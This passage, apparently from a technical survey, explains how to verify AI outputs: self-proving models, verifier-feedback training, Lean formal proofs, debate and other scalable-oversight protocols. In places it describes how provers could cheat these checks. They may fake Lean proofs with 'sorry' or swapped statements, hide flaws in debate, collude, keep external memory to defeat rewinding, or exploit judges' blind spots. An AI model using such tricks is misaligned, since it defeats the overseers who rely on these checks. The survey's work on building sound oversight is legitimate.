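The verifier needs both checks. If a prover claims that the GCD is 9, it passes the second check, because 9 divides both numbers. It fails the first, because 252 and 198 are multiples of 18, so a × 252 + b × 198 is a multiple of 18 for any integers a and b and can't equal 9. If the prover claims 36, it can pass the first check by sending 8 and −10, since 2,016 − 1,980 = 36, but it fails the second, because 198 divided by 36 leaves a remainder of 18. The verifier must also require a positive answer, or a prover could get −18 accepted by sending −4 and 5.

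This verifier is deterministic and non-interactive, and its soundness error is 0. It needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find a GCD, takes up to about twenty divisions for numbers below 10,000. The verifier therefore saves little computation, and finding a GCD doesn't require a language model, but the example is useful for testing whether a model can learn to produce proofs at all.

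### Learning from accepted transcripts

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each change follows the gradient of some score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The model should learn to make V accept, but V is an ordinary program that returns yes or no, and its decision can't be differentiated. Amit and colleagues give two training methods that avoid this problem.

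Transcript Learning has the model imitate successful conversations:

1. Draw an input from μ, run an honest prover with V, and record the transcript, which consists of the answer, V's questions and the prover's replies.
2. Feed the transcript to the model token by token, a token being the unit of text that the model generates in one step. For each token that came from the prover, note the probability that the model gave it.
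3. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of each of these probabilities and add the gradients up. Multiply the sum by the product of all the probabilities, and change θ by a small step in the resulting direction.
4. Repeat with a new input.

The product in step 3 is the probability that the model, given the same questions, would reproduce the prover's side of the transcript exactly. The gradient of a product equals the product times the sum of the gradients of its factors' logarithms. So on average, each step follows the gradient of the agreement A(θ), the probability that the model reproduces the prover's side of a randomly drawn transcript.

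Agreement is a lower bound on Verifiability, because V accepts every recorded transcript and may also accept other proofs. For example, suppose the recorded proof for 252 and 198 is the coefficients 4 and −5. If the model sends −7 and 9 instead, V still accepts, since −1,764 + 1,782 = 18, but the answer doesn't count toward agreement.

For an untrained model, the product in step 3 can be so small that the parameters hardly move. If the prover's side has 20 tokens and the model guesses each one uniformly from 210 symbols, the product is about 10^−46. Standard language-model training leaves out the product, so it follows the gradient of the average log-probability instead.

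The method also needs a supply of accepted transcripts. If the proof system is doubly efficient, the learner can generate them by running the honest prover. Otherwise it may be possible to choose a proof first and then construct a question for it. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. Choosing 2, 3 and 7 gives 43, which is prime. For large numbers, finding a prime this way usually takes several attempts.

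However, questions built backwards may differ from the ones users ask. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general skill. They recommend using varied generators and testing the model on inputs from outside the training distribution.

### Learning from the verifier's decisions

The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), needs no recorded transcripts. The model makes its own attempts:

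1. Draw an input from μ and let the model generate an answer.
2. Simulate V's questions and let the model reply to each.
3. If V rejects, leave θ unchanged.
4. If V accepts, compute the gradient of the log-probability of every token the model generated, add the gradients up, and change θ by a small step in that direction.

This makes successful attempts more likely. On average, the step follows the gradient of Verifiability itself, not just of a lower bound. Verifiability is the total probability of the transcripts that V accepts, and the gradient of each transcript's probability is that probability times the sum of the log-probability gradients. Because the model generates the transcripts, each one already appears with the right frequency, so the method doesn't need the product from Transcript Learning.

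The method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the reward. Running a verifier takes far fewer resources than asking a person, but it gives only one bit of information at the end of the conversation, which doesn't identify the reply that went wrong.

RLVF therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If V accepts one attempt in a million, the learner must generate about a million transcripts for each change to θ, and if V accepts none, θ never changes. Amit and colleagues suggest using Transcript Learning to reach a modest Verifiability and then RLVF to raise it.

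This kind of training rewards the model for a wrong answer whenever V mistakenly accepts it. Soundness limits how often that can happen, because the bound s holds for every prover, including any that training could produce. A reward based on faulty unit tests has no such limit.

### A convergence theorem and its main assumption

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning works under certain conditions. They assume that:

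- the agreement A(θ) is a concave function of θ;
- some θ of length at most B achieves an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2;
- no token's log-probability has a gradient longer than L;
- a transcript contains at most C tokens.

Then training on 4C²B²L²/ε² transcripts gives a model whose expected Verifiability is at least 1 − ε. Halving ε quadruples the number of transcripts needed, and so does doubling the length of the proofs. Shorter proofs also give the verifier less to read.

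The proof treats training as gradient ascent on A(θ), where each step follows a noisy gradient estimate of length at most CL. A standard result for concave functions then implies that the expected agreement after N steps is within BCL/√N of the best available. With the stated number of transcripts, this gap is at most ε/2.

The concavity assumption is the weak point. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent will approach the best value. Neural networks don't have this property in general, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the assumption as a common simplification that makes clean analysis possible. But it can't hold over the whole parameter space unless the function is constant, because any other concave function falls without limit in some direction, and a probability can't fall below zero. At best, the assumption describes a limited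 region around a good solution.

The second condition also restricts the source of the transcripts. If the source picks at random among many valid proofs, even a perfect model can't predict which one it will pick, so agreement stays low. The theorem suits sources that always give the same proof for the same input. RLVF has no convergence theorem yet.

### The GCD experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model, with 8 layers and 6.3 million parameters, from scratch on only GCD problems. They sampled the inputs from 1 to 10,000, favoring small numbers, and wrote them in base 210. Training with transcripts took 100,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, or about 100 million examples counting repeats. The paper gives the size of the underlying dataset as about one million examples in one place and about ten million in another. The test used 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

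| Training method | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not measured |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time. Since this verifier never accepts a wrong answer, about 38% of the model's answers were right but had no valid proof. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on the 60.3% is about three percentage points, so the differences in Verifiability between the methods are real. The differences in accuracy among the three self-proving models are too small to distinguish from chance.

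RLVF helped but was slow, taking four million steps over a month and four days on a single graphics processor. The paper gives the starting model's Verifiability as 40% in the text and 48% in a figure caption, but the improvement was large from either baseline.

Annotations worked best and took far less time, about 75 minutes per run. They are intermediate steps of the calculation, which the model learns to write out before the proof. For 252 and 198, Euclid's algorithm produces the remainders 54, 36, 18 and 0, and it can also track the coefficients. The annotated transcripts include the first few of these steps, up to a cutoff T. A simple program then removes them, so the verifier receives only the answer and the two coefficients. The annotations add no work for the verifier, and errors in them can't affect soundness.

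If a model had only learned to carry out Euclid's algorithm for T steps, it could prove its answer only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within T steps. Amit and colleagues estimated the fraction of such pairs for each cutoff and found that every model's Verifiability was higher. The models had learned something beyond the steps they wrote down, though the experiment doesn't show what.

The base in which the numbers were written also had a small effect. Across 68 bases, models did a few percentage points better when the base had more distinct prime factors (base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, has four).

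These results show that a small model can learn to prove its answers to one easy kind of question. They provide little evidence about interactive proofs, because the GCD verifier sends the model no challenges. In a protocol like sumcheck, the model would have to answer random challenges with exact arithmetic in a large field, and one wrong digit would make the proof fail. At present, each new kind of question also needs its own trained model. Amit and colleagues say a natural next step is a single model that can satisfy many verifiers.

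### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers of large language models commonly use a similar method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its output passes an automatic check. The check might compare a final number with a stored answer or run the model's program on some tests.

Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of their RLVF, with an added penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They credit RLVR with state-of-the-art performance on full-scale models and with uses in medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. The two update rules are very close, but that doesn't show that RLVR came from RLVF. Amit and colleagues also describe RLVF as the policy-gradient method with the verifier's decision as its reward. The policy-gradient method dates from the 1990s, and other researchers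 could have arrived at RLVR from it without using RLVF.

For users, it matters more whether a check is still available after training. Comparing an output with a stored answer works only when someone already has the answer, so it can't help Bob with a new question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in self-proving models the verifier checks each answer when it is used, whereas much other work uses verification only to train the model. RLVR may well make a model more accurate on average, but that doesn't establish that a particular answer is correct. Many of its checks also have no proof of soundness. The same is true of prover-verifier games, which train the verifier along with the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely instead on a hand-crafted verifier.

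### Formal mathematics

The largest collection of answers that models have proved to a fixed verifier is in formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing their proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. The verifier is a relatively small program called the kernel, which checks every step, and the prover is a model that writes Lean proofs. As in the GCD example, the verifier uses no randomness and sends the prover no queries. If Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel has no bugs, the soundness error is 0. Amit and colleagues say that one can view earlier models that write formal proofs as self-proving models for particular proof systems.

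Checking ordinary written proofs takes much more work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether they were correct without expert review. Scientific American reports that for a later round of the same challenge, the organisers paid experts to grade the models' answers over two days at Harvard. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

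Models have become much better at writing formal proofs during 2026. At the start of June, ByteDance's Seed Prover led the Lean project's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 45 solved. By early September, Axiom Prover led with 264. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the organisers add new problems between releases.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems, including a new upper bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, then wrote a Lean proof for each. Finding all ten arguments cost roughly $2,000 at a released model's prices. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's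 *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the company said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

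Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but the kernel would have rejected a formal version of the faulty step.

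Mathematicians worry mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be right or fixable but thinks that some of the unformalized proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell argued that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

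The 42% leaves out the problems on which the model failed, so it doesn't measure Verifiability. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have Lean proofs, or about 4% of the 4,000 problems posed. That figure is closer to what Verifiability measures, but it probably underestimates what the model can do, because OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs and a result without one may still be right. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make such estimates easier.

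### The statement that the checker reads

A Lean proof certifies that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the statement uses. It doesn't certify that the result is new or important, or that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

One risk is that a proof file can compile without proving the intended theorem. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and compiles the file with only a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the theorem, or prove a slightly different theorem under the expected name. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a post by a developer of Lean tools, warns that many newcomers may not know the pitfalls of trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The developer keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory and uses two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator,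 to check the finished proofs against them. The Lean leaderboard also uses Comparator, and people review each problem before it enters the benchmark.

These tools stop a prover from changing the statement, but they can't check whether the statement expresses the intended claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unsolved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might formalize it as "for every even n above 2, there are numbers p and q with p prime and n = p + q", forgetting to require that q is prime. A model can prove this in one line by taking p = 2 and q = n − 2. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, but it doesn't settle Goldbach's conjecture.

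Other mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is true whatever its conclusion, because no case satisfies those assumptions.

A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For its benchmark, the Lean project looks for problems that can be stated mostly with definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, plus perhaps a page of extra material. Research on new objects may need many new definitions, each of which could be subtly wrong. Reading the statement and definitions matters most when a model writes both the statement and the proof, because the kernel doesn't compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript.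 For the ten results in August, OpenAI says its staff helped formalize the proofs and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. A reader who doesn't want to rely on OpenAI's assurance has to check the statements as well.

The same problem can affect any specification. Suppose V is sound for a function F′, but the user wants F*, and the two differ on a share δ of inputs. A β-self-proving model then gives the answer the user wants with probability at least β − s − δ. A small δ has little effect on this average, but on the inputs where F′ and F* differ, V can accept the wrong answer every time, and soundness gives the user no protection. RLVF makes this worse by rewarding the model for giving the wrong answer with a valid proof on those inputs.

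## Verification when correctness depends on human judgement

A specification can be exact except where it depends on decisions that only a person can make. For example, suppose a language model drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses, and the client wants an experienced lawyer to find every clause acceptable. The specification is a short program that shows the lawyer each clause and approves the contract if the lawyer accepts them all. Nobody can write the lawyer's judgement, which is one step of this program, as code.

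Complexity theorists treat a step that requires human judgement as a query to an oracle, a source of answers that a program can consult but not replace. The oracle could also be a laboratory test or a large database such as the web. In the theory, an oracle is a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. A human expert, such as a lawyer, may hesitate or change her mind, but most of the results below ignore this.

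The verifier now needs both computing time and the expert's answers to its questions, and the answers are usually much more expensive. If the lawyer needs ten minutes per clause, she takes about 167 hours to read the whole contract. Chen and colleagues, who also use the example of a long contract, point out that this would be far too expensive for a developer who needs her verdict for a single training label.

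### Why the classical proofs stop working

A proof system relativizes if its guarantees still hold when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Its proof turns the computation into a polynomial, which the verifier evaluates at a random point at the end of sumcheck. A lawyer acting as the oracle can say whether clause 17 is acceptable, but the verifier would need a value at a point that isn't a clause. A multilinear extension would define that value, but it depends on the answers for all 1,000 clauses, so the verifier would still have to ask about every clause.

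Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as claiming that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The claim is right about the contract, but it seems too strong in general, since a developer can use ordinary proofs wherever the specification is complete, as in formal mathematics.

No protocol can check every computation that queries an oracle in much less time than it takes to run the computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for random oracles, whose answers are independent coin flips. The result covers interactive protocols, and it holds even if the verifier needs protection only from provers with limited computing power.

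Suppose a computation asks a random oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A verifier always accepts honest proofs but puts only 100 of the questions to the oracle itself. A cheating prover can pick one of the 1,000 questions at random, pretend the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise run the honest prover's program. Its claim is then false, because changing one answer changes whether the total is odd or even. Unless the verifier asks the oracle that question, it sees exactly what it would see if the changed answer were real, so it accepts. The prover's messages don't reveal which answer was changed, so the verifier has at most a 10% chance of asking that question and accepts the false claim at least 90% of the time.

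So when the output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check almost every answer. Avoiding this requires an extra assumption, and researchers have tried assumptions about the provers, the computation and the oracle.

### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two provers defend opposite claims in front of a weak verifier. In the contract example, the proponent claims that the lawyer would accept all 1,000 clauses. The opponent names one clause that the lawyer would reject, and the lawyer reads that clause. She answers one question instead of 1,000, and the debate exposes the false claim even if only one clause is bad.

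The same idea works for long computations whose steps depend on each other. Say the proponent claims that a computation of a million steps ends in "approve":

1. The proponent states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through.
2. The opponent picks the half that it says contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 rounds only one step remains.
4. The verifier checks this step. If the step is a query, it asks the expert.

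If the original claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false at every stage, and an honest opponent can pick a false one. If the claim is true and the proponent is honest, both halves are always true, so the opponent can't win. In both cases, the expert answers at most one question, but the verifier also has to handle 20 descriptions of the memory.

This halving also shows why debate covers all of PSPACE. A computation with polynomial memory can take exponentially many steps, but halving reduces 2^1000 steps to a single step in only 1,000 rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate protocols can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The halving argument doesn't depend on how the oracle finds its answers, so it relativizes. According to Chen and colleagues, adding a second prover restores the relativization that IP = PSPACE lacks.

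The 2018 paper assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later introduced doubly efficient debate, in which the honest debaters run in polynomial time. In the halving protocol, honest debaters only need to run the computation once and remember what its memory contained. But the computation includes all the lawyer's answers, and having her read every clause would defeat the purpose, so the debaters have to predict what she would say. An honest opponent that predicts badly may point to the wrong clause.

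Debate's guarantee also requires one of the debaters to be honest, which ordinary soundness does not. Chen and colleagues note that debate assumes the two models have the right incentives and are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that this last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If both debaters are copies of a model that overlooks a certain kind of bad clause, or if they cooperate, neither will point it out.

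### Arguments with a hidden flaw

An honest debater may lose to a dishonest one of equal ability. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the dishonest debater makes a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

For example, suppose the debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is in fact the product of two 300-digit primes. The dishonest debater argues that N is prime because no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. It splits this range into a thousand parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can run a standard test and find that N isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. But to identify the false claim round after round, it would have to factor N, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for numbers of this size. If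 it guesses, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the right part in the first round.

The verifier can't solve this by siding with whoever claims there is a hidden flaw, since a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument. In this example the honest debater could present its own test instead, but for many questions it will have no independent evidence.

Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem when the specification fixes the computation, because an honest opponent can run it and look for the first step that differs from the other debater's version. The problem arises when the debaters choose how to break the question down, which is likely to be common because people often want help with tasks they can't write a procedure for.

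In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to challenge one of the estimates. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably tell which estimates are wrong. The honest side can then win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under a stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in the estimates don't add up to a different final answer.

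### A single prover and a robust computation

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed doing without the second prover. They avoid the impossibility result by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They argue this is a natural condition when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that a few mistakes could change would not mean much.

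Their simplest protocol for robust computations combines Kilian's argument with a spot check:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question with its answer. It hashes the list as in Kilian's method and sends the root.
2. The prover uses Kilian's argument to show that it knows a list that matches this root, and that the computation, if it uses the listed answers, asks the listed questions and accepts.
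3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions. The prover reveals those entries, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle, and accepts if all the answers agree.

The argument in step 2 doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers are part of the list. If the claim is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. The spot check therefore misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. Chen and colleagues state a soundness error of 1/2 for the whole protocol, which allows for the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

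If a computation tolerates 5% wrong answers, a spot check in which the verifier asks the expert 40 questions misses a false claim with probability about 13%. With 270 questions, the probability falls to about one in a million. At ten minutes per question, the expert spends under seven hours on the smaller check and 45 hours on the larger one. These numbers are the same whether the whole computation uses 1,000 expert answers or ten million.

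### Soundness without cryptography

Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It uses interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long document. The verifier must reject, with high probability, any document that differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every document with a required property. Here the document is the true list of questions and answers, and the property is that the computation accepts when it uses that list. If the claim is false, robustness implies that the true list is far from every accepting list, so the verifier will probably reject.

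But the verifier doesn't have the true list. It has to ask the prover for the entries it needs, and the prover may lie. The verifier can check an answer by querying the oracle, but it also has to use the GKR protocol to check that the computation would really generate the question. This works only if the questions don't depend on earlier answers, since GKR can't handle a computation that contains oracle queries.

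Often they do depend on earlier answers. For example, the lawyer's reading of the word "delivery" may determine what to ask about the penalty clauses. The protocol then sorts the questions into levels, where each level depends only on answers from lower levels, and works downwards:

1. The prover sends a checksum of the list for each level.
2. The two parties run a proof of proximity for the final output. This leaves the verifier with a few entries to check at each level.
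3. The verifier gets these entries from the prover and checks their answers with the oracle.
4. To check the questions at the top level, the two parties run another proof of proximity, which shows that these questions follow from the answers at the levels below. They repeat this one level at a time.
5. The questions at the lowest level depend only on the input, so the parties check them with GKR.

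The checksums stop the prover from cheating between levels. A proof of proximity shows only that some list close to the true one leads to the questions the prover sent. Many lists are close to the true one, and without the checksums the prover could choose among them after seeing the verifier's requests. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, which ensures that no two of these lists share a checksum, so at most one can match and the prover can no longer choose.

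Chen and colleagues compare the resources their protocols need. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions asked during the computation, d is the number of levels and D is the depth of the circuit. The soundness error is 2^−σ in the first two rows. The entries omit constant and logarithmic factors, as well as factors for question length and cryptographic strength.

| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's time | Queries to the oracle | Rounds |
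|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, one level | Any prover | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Robust computation, d levels | Any prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust computation, any number of levels | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | n | 1 | log n |

In the first two rows, the verifier's time still grows with the number of questions. If ℓ is 100,000, ε is 5% and D is 20, the term εℓD is also 100,000. The verifier then saves a great deal of the expert's time but little or none of its own.

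### An oracle that is a polynomial

The protocol in the last row of the table requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field, instead of restricting the computation. The prover commits to a polynomial G that gives the questions and a polynomial F that gives the answers, and uses Kilian's argument to show that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle one question, G(u). It accepts if the oracle's answer is F(u).

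If the prover has changed even one answer, F differs from the polynomial that gives the true answers. As in sumcheck, the two polynomials almost certainly have different values at the random point, which reveals the change. For a computation with a billion gates and an oracle of degree 1,000, they agree on at most about 10^12 of the at least 10^38 points in a field of 2^128 elements.

This protocol doesn't require robustness, but the question G(u) is a random field element and almost never one of the computation's real questions, so a lawyer couldn't answer it. One can extend a database to a low-degree polynomial, and Chen and colleagues suggest the web as an example. But someone the verifier trusts then has to compute values of the extension, and computing even one value directly takes time proportional to the size of the whole database.

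### When one wrong clause matters

The client's rule of approving the contract only if every clause is acceptable is not robust. If one of the 1,000 clauses is bad, a prover can get the contract approved by lying about one answer, or 0.1% of the list. A verifier that makes 40 random checks has a 4% chance of finding the lie. Setting ε low enough to be safe would take more than 2,000 checks, and it would be cheaper to ask the lawyer about every clause.

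If the verifier uses the protocol with ε = 5% and accepts, it can still conclude that at most about 5% of the clauses are bad, apart from the soundness error. This may be enough for grading the general quality of a draft, but not for a contract in which one clause could bankrupt the client, or for a security review of a program with one exploitable line.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several experts each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against experts' random mistakes, but in the contract example it gives almost no protection against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. With k lawyers per clause, the list has 1,000k answers, and the prover needs to falsify just over half of the k answers about one clause. Majority rule therefore tolerates less than 0.05% wrong answers, however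 large k is. The verifier would need more than 4,000 opinions, over four times as many as it would need to ask one lawyer about each clause.

Redundancy would help only if each question covered many clauses, just as each entry in Freivalds' check combines a whole row of a matrix. The verifier could ask whether a random half of the contract contains anything unacceptable. To hide a single bad clause, the prover would have to lie in answer to about half of all such questions. But the lawyer would have to read 500 clauses to answer just one.

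Debate can find a single bad clause with one question to the lawyer, but only if the opponent is honest. The single-prover protocols for robust computations do not need an honest prover, but they can miss that clause.

Chen and colleagues list how many useful tasks are robust as a question that is still open, along with whether one can implement their protocols efficiently. They also leave open how to check tasks we don't know how to do, because their verifier needs a description of the computation, which means someone must have written down exactly which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

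### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness assumption but also lets the verifier rewind the model. A developer can save a model's state, continue the conversation, and later restore the saved state. The model then has no memory of what happened in between.

Rewinding replaces the hashing in Kilian's method as a way to stop the prover from adapting its proof to the verifier's questions. The protocol goes roughly like this:

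1. The prover computes a long encoded proof, which contains its claimed oracle answers and the value of every gate in the computation. It keeps the proof to itself.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the proof, restores the saved state, asks for another symbol, and so on.
4. Using the symbols, it checks that the computation accepts with the claimed answers. It also recovers a random sample of the claimed answers, about 1/ε of them, and compares them with the oracle's.

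The prover answers each question in step 3 without knowing any of the others, so it can do no better than if it had fixed the whole proof in advance. As with a PCP, the encoding lets the verifier detect errors from a few symbols. The full protocol uses several such proofs, and the verifier sends random challenges between them.

A single run has a soundness error of at most 1/3, even against provers with unlimited computing power, and repeating the run reduces the error. During preprocessing, the verifier reads the description of the computation once. After that, its running time grows only with 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, ignoring logarithmic factors. The prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the computation. The protocol uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage, partly because AI systems are now producing claimed attacks on long-standing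 hardness assumptions, though those claims are still under review.

The new assumption is that the prover has no memory outside the state that the verifier restores. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover can use external storage. A model that could save a file or send a message to another copy of itself could keep track of the verifier's questions. So the method suits a developer who tests a model in a closed environment. A user of a company's chatbot could resend an earlier part of a conversation but couldn't be sure that the company's server had kept no record of the rest.

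Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a computation with an artificial judge, modelled on an experiment in the 2018 debate paper. The judge is a small neural network that guesses a handwritten digit from six of the image's pixels and is right about 59% of the time. The computation shows it many random six-pixel views of the same image and reports whether most of its guesses are a given digit. At a soundness error of 2^−40, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, whether the computation made 256 queries or 67 million. At the largest size, the verifier's computing time was about an eighth that of running the computation directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct run.

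The number of queries was small because the chosen cases were robust. Guan and colleagues used only images on which the smallest computation tolerated at least 12.5% wrong answers, and the typical computation in the test tolerated about 30%. They also point out that a verifier could estimate such a majority without a prover, from about the same number of random views. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test computations do neither. So no experiment has yet used a realistic task that is both robust and too complicated for simple sampling.

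### When the evidence has to stay secret

In the contract example, the client can show the lawyer any clause. In other cases, the prover can't reveal the material that the experts' answers depend on. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The assessment depends on a physician's judgement of medical records that the employer has no right to see. In another example, a company claims that its new molecule passes laboratory tests, but its business partner can't run the tests without a sample, which would reveal the molecule's structure.

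Under standard cryptographic assumptions, zero-knowledge proofs exist for any claim with a written proof that an ordinary program can check. Chiesa and colleagues showed that this does not hold in general when the check involves an oracle, even if the verifier can spend as much time as the computation takes, or much more. For random oracles, there is a computation for which no protocol can hide the secret, even if the verifier needs protection only from provers with limited computing power.

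The proof is similar to the argument about odd and even above. Imagine a table of coin flips with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. The company claims that at least one molecule passes every test. If none does, a cheating prover can pick a molecule at random and run the honest prover's program while pretending that this molecule passed everything. The verifier can detect the lie only by looking up the molecule's real results. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims must therefore look up the secret molecule's results in honest runs too, which it can do only if it has learned what the molecule is.

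A second prover doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the verifier. If only the proponent knows it, the opponent and the verifier can pool what they learn, so the same argument applies to them as a single verifier. However, the proof assumes that the test results are independent and random. Results for real molecules follow patterns, so the proof doesn't rule out a private protocol for a particular laboratory test.

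Chiesa and colleagues also show that signed oracle answers solve the problem. The physician attaches a digital signature to each question and answer, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The prover then uses an ordinary zero-knowledge argument to show that it has records and signed answers that make the computation accept. The verifier learns nothing about the records beyond this, and it relies on the signatures instead of querying the physician. The protocol works for every computation with such an oracle and requires little work from the verifier. Besides the signatures, its only cryptographic requirement is a collision-resistant hash function.

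Signed answers would also work for the contract, where robustness fails. If the lawyer rejects one clause, the prover can't produce her signature on a "yes" for it. But the prover needs a signed answer to every question, so the lawyer still has to read all 1,000 clauses. Only people who check the contract after her are spared that reading. The company could instead use a model to predict the lawyer's answers, running on trusted hardware that signs them. This would be much cheaper, but the signatures would certify the model's predictions rather than the lawyer's own answers. In either case, the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key private.

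## Checkers with no proof of soundness: tests, trained verifiers and model judges

Most checks that developers run on models' outputs have no soundness theorem. The developer runs a program on some test inputs, or has a trained verifier, another model or a person judge the output. At best, the developer has measured the checker's false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepted in some sample.

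That rate is an average over the wrong outputs in the sample, whereas a soundness error bounds the chance of acceptance for every wrong output. Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer that cites a theorem by name, whether or not the theorem applies, and rejects all other wrong answers. If 2% of ordinary models' wrong answers cite a theorem by name, its measured rate will be 2%, but a model that learns to cite a theorem every time will get all of its wrong answers accepted. A developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts, or a user who regenerates an answer until the judge accepts it, selects for outputs that pass, including wrong ones, even without intending to.

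### Unit tests

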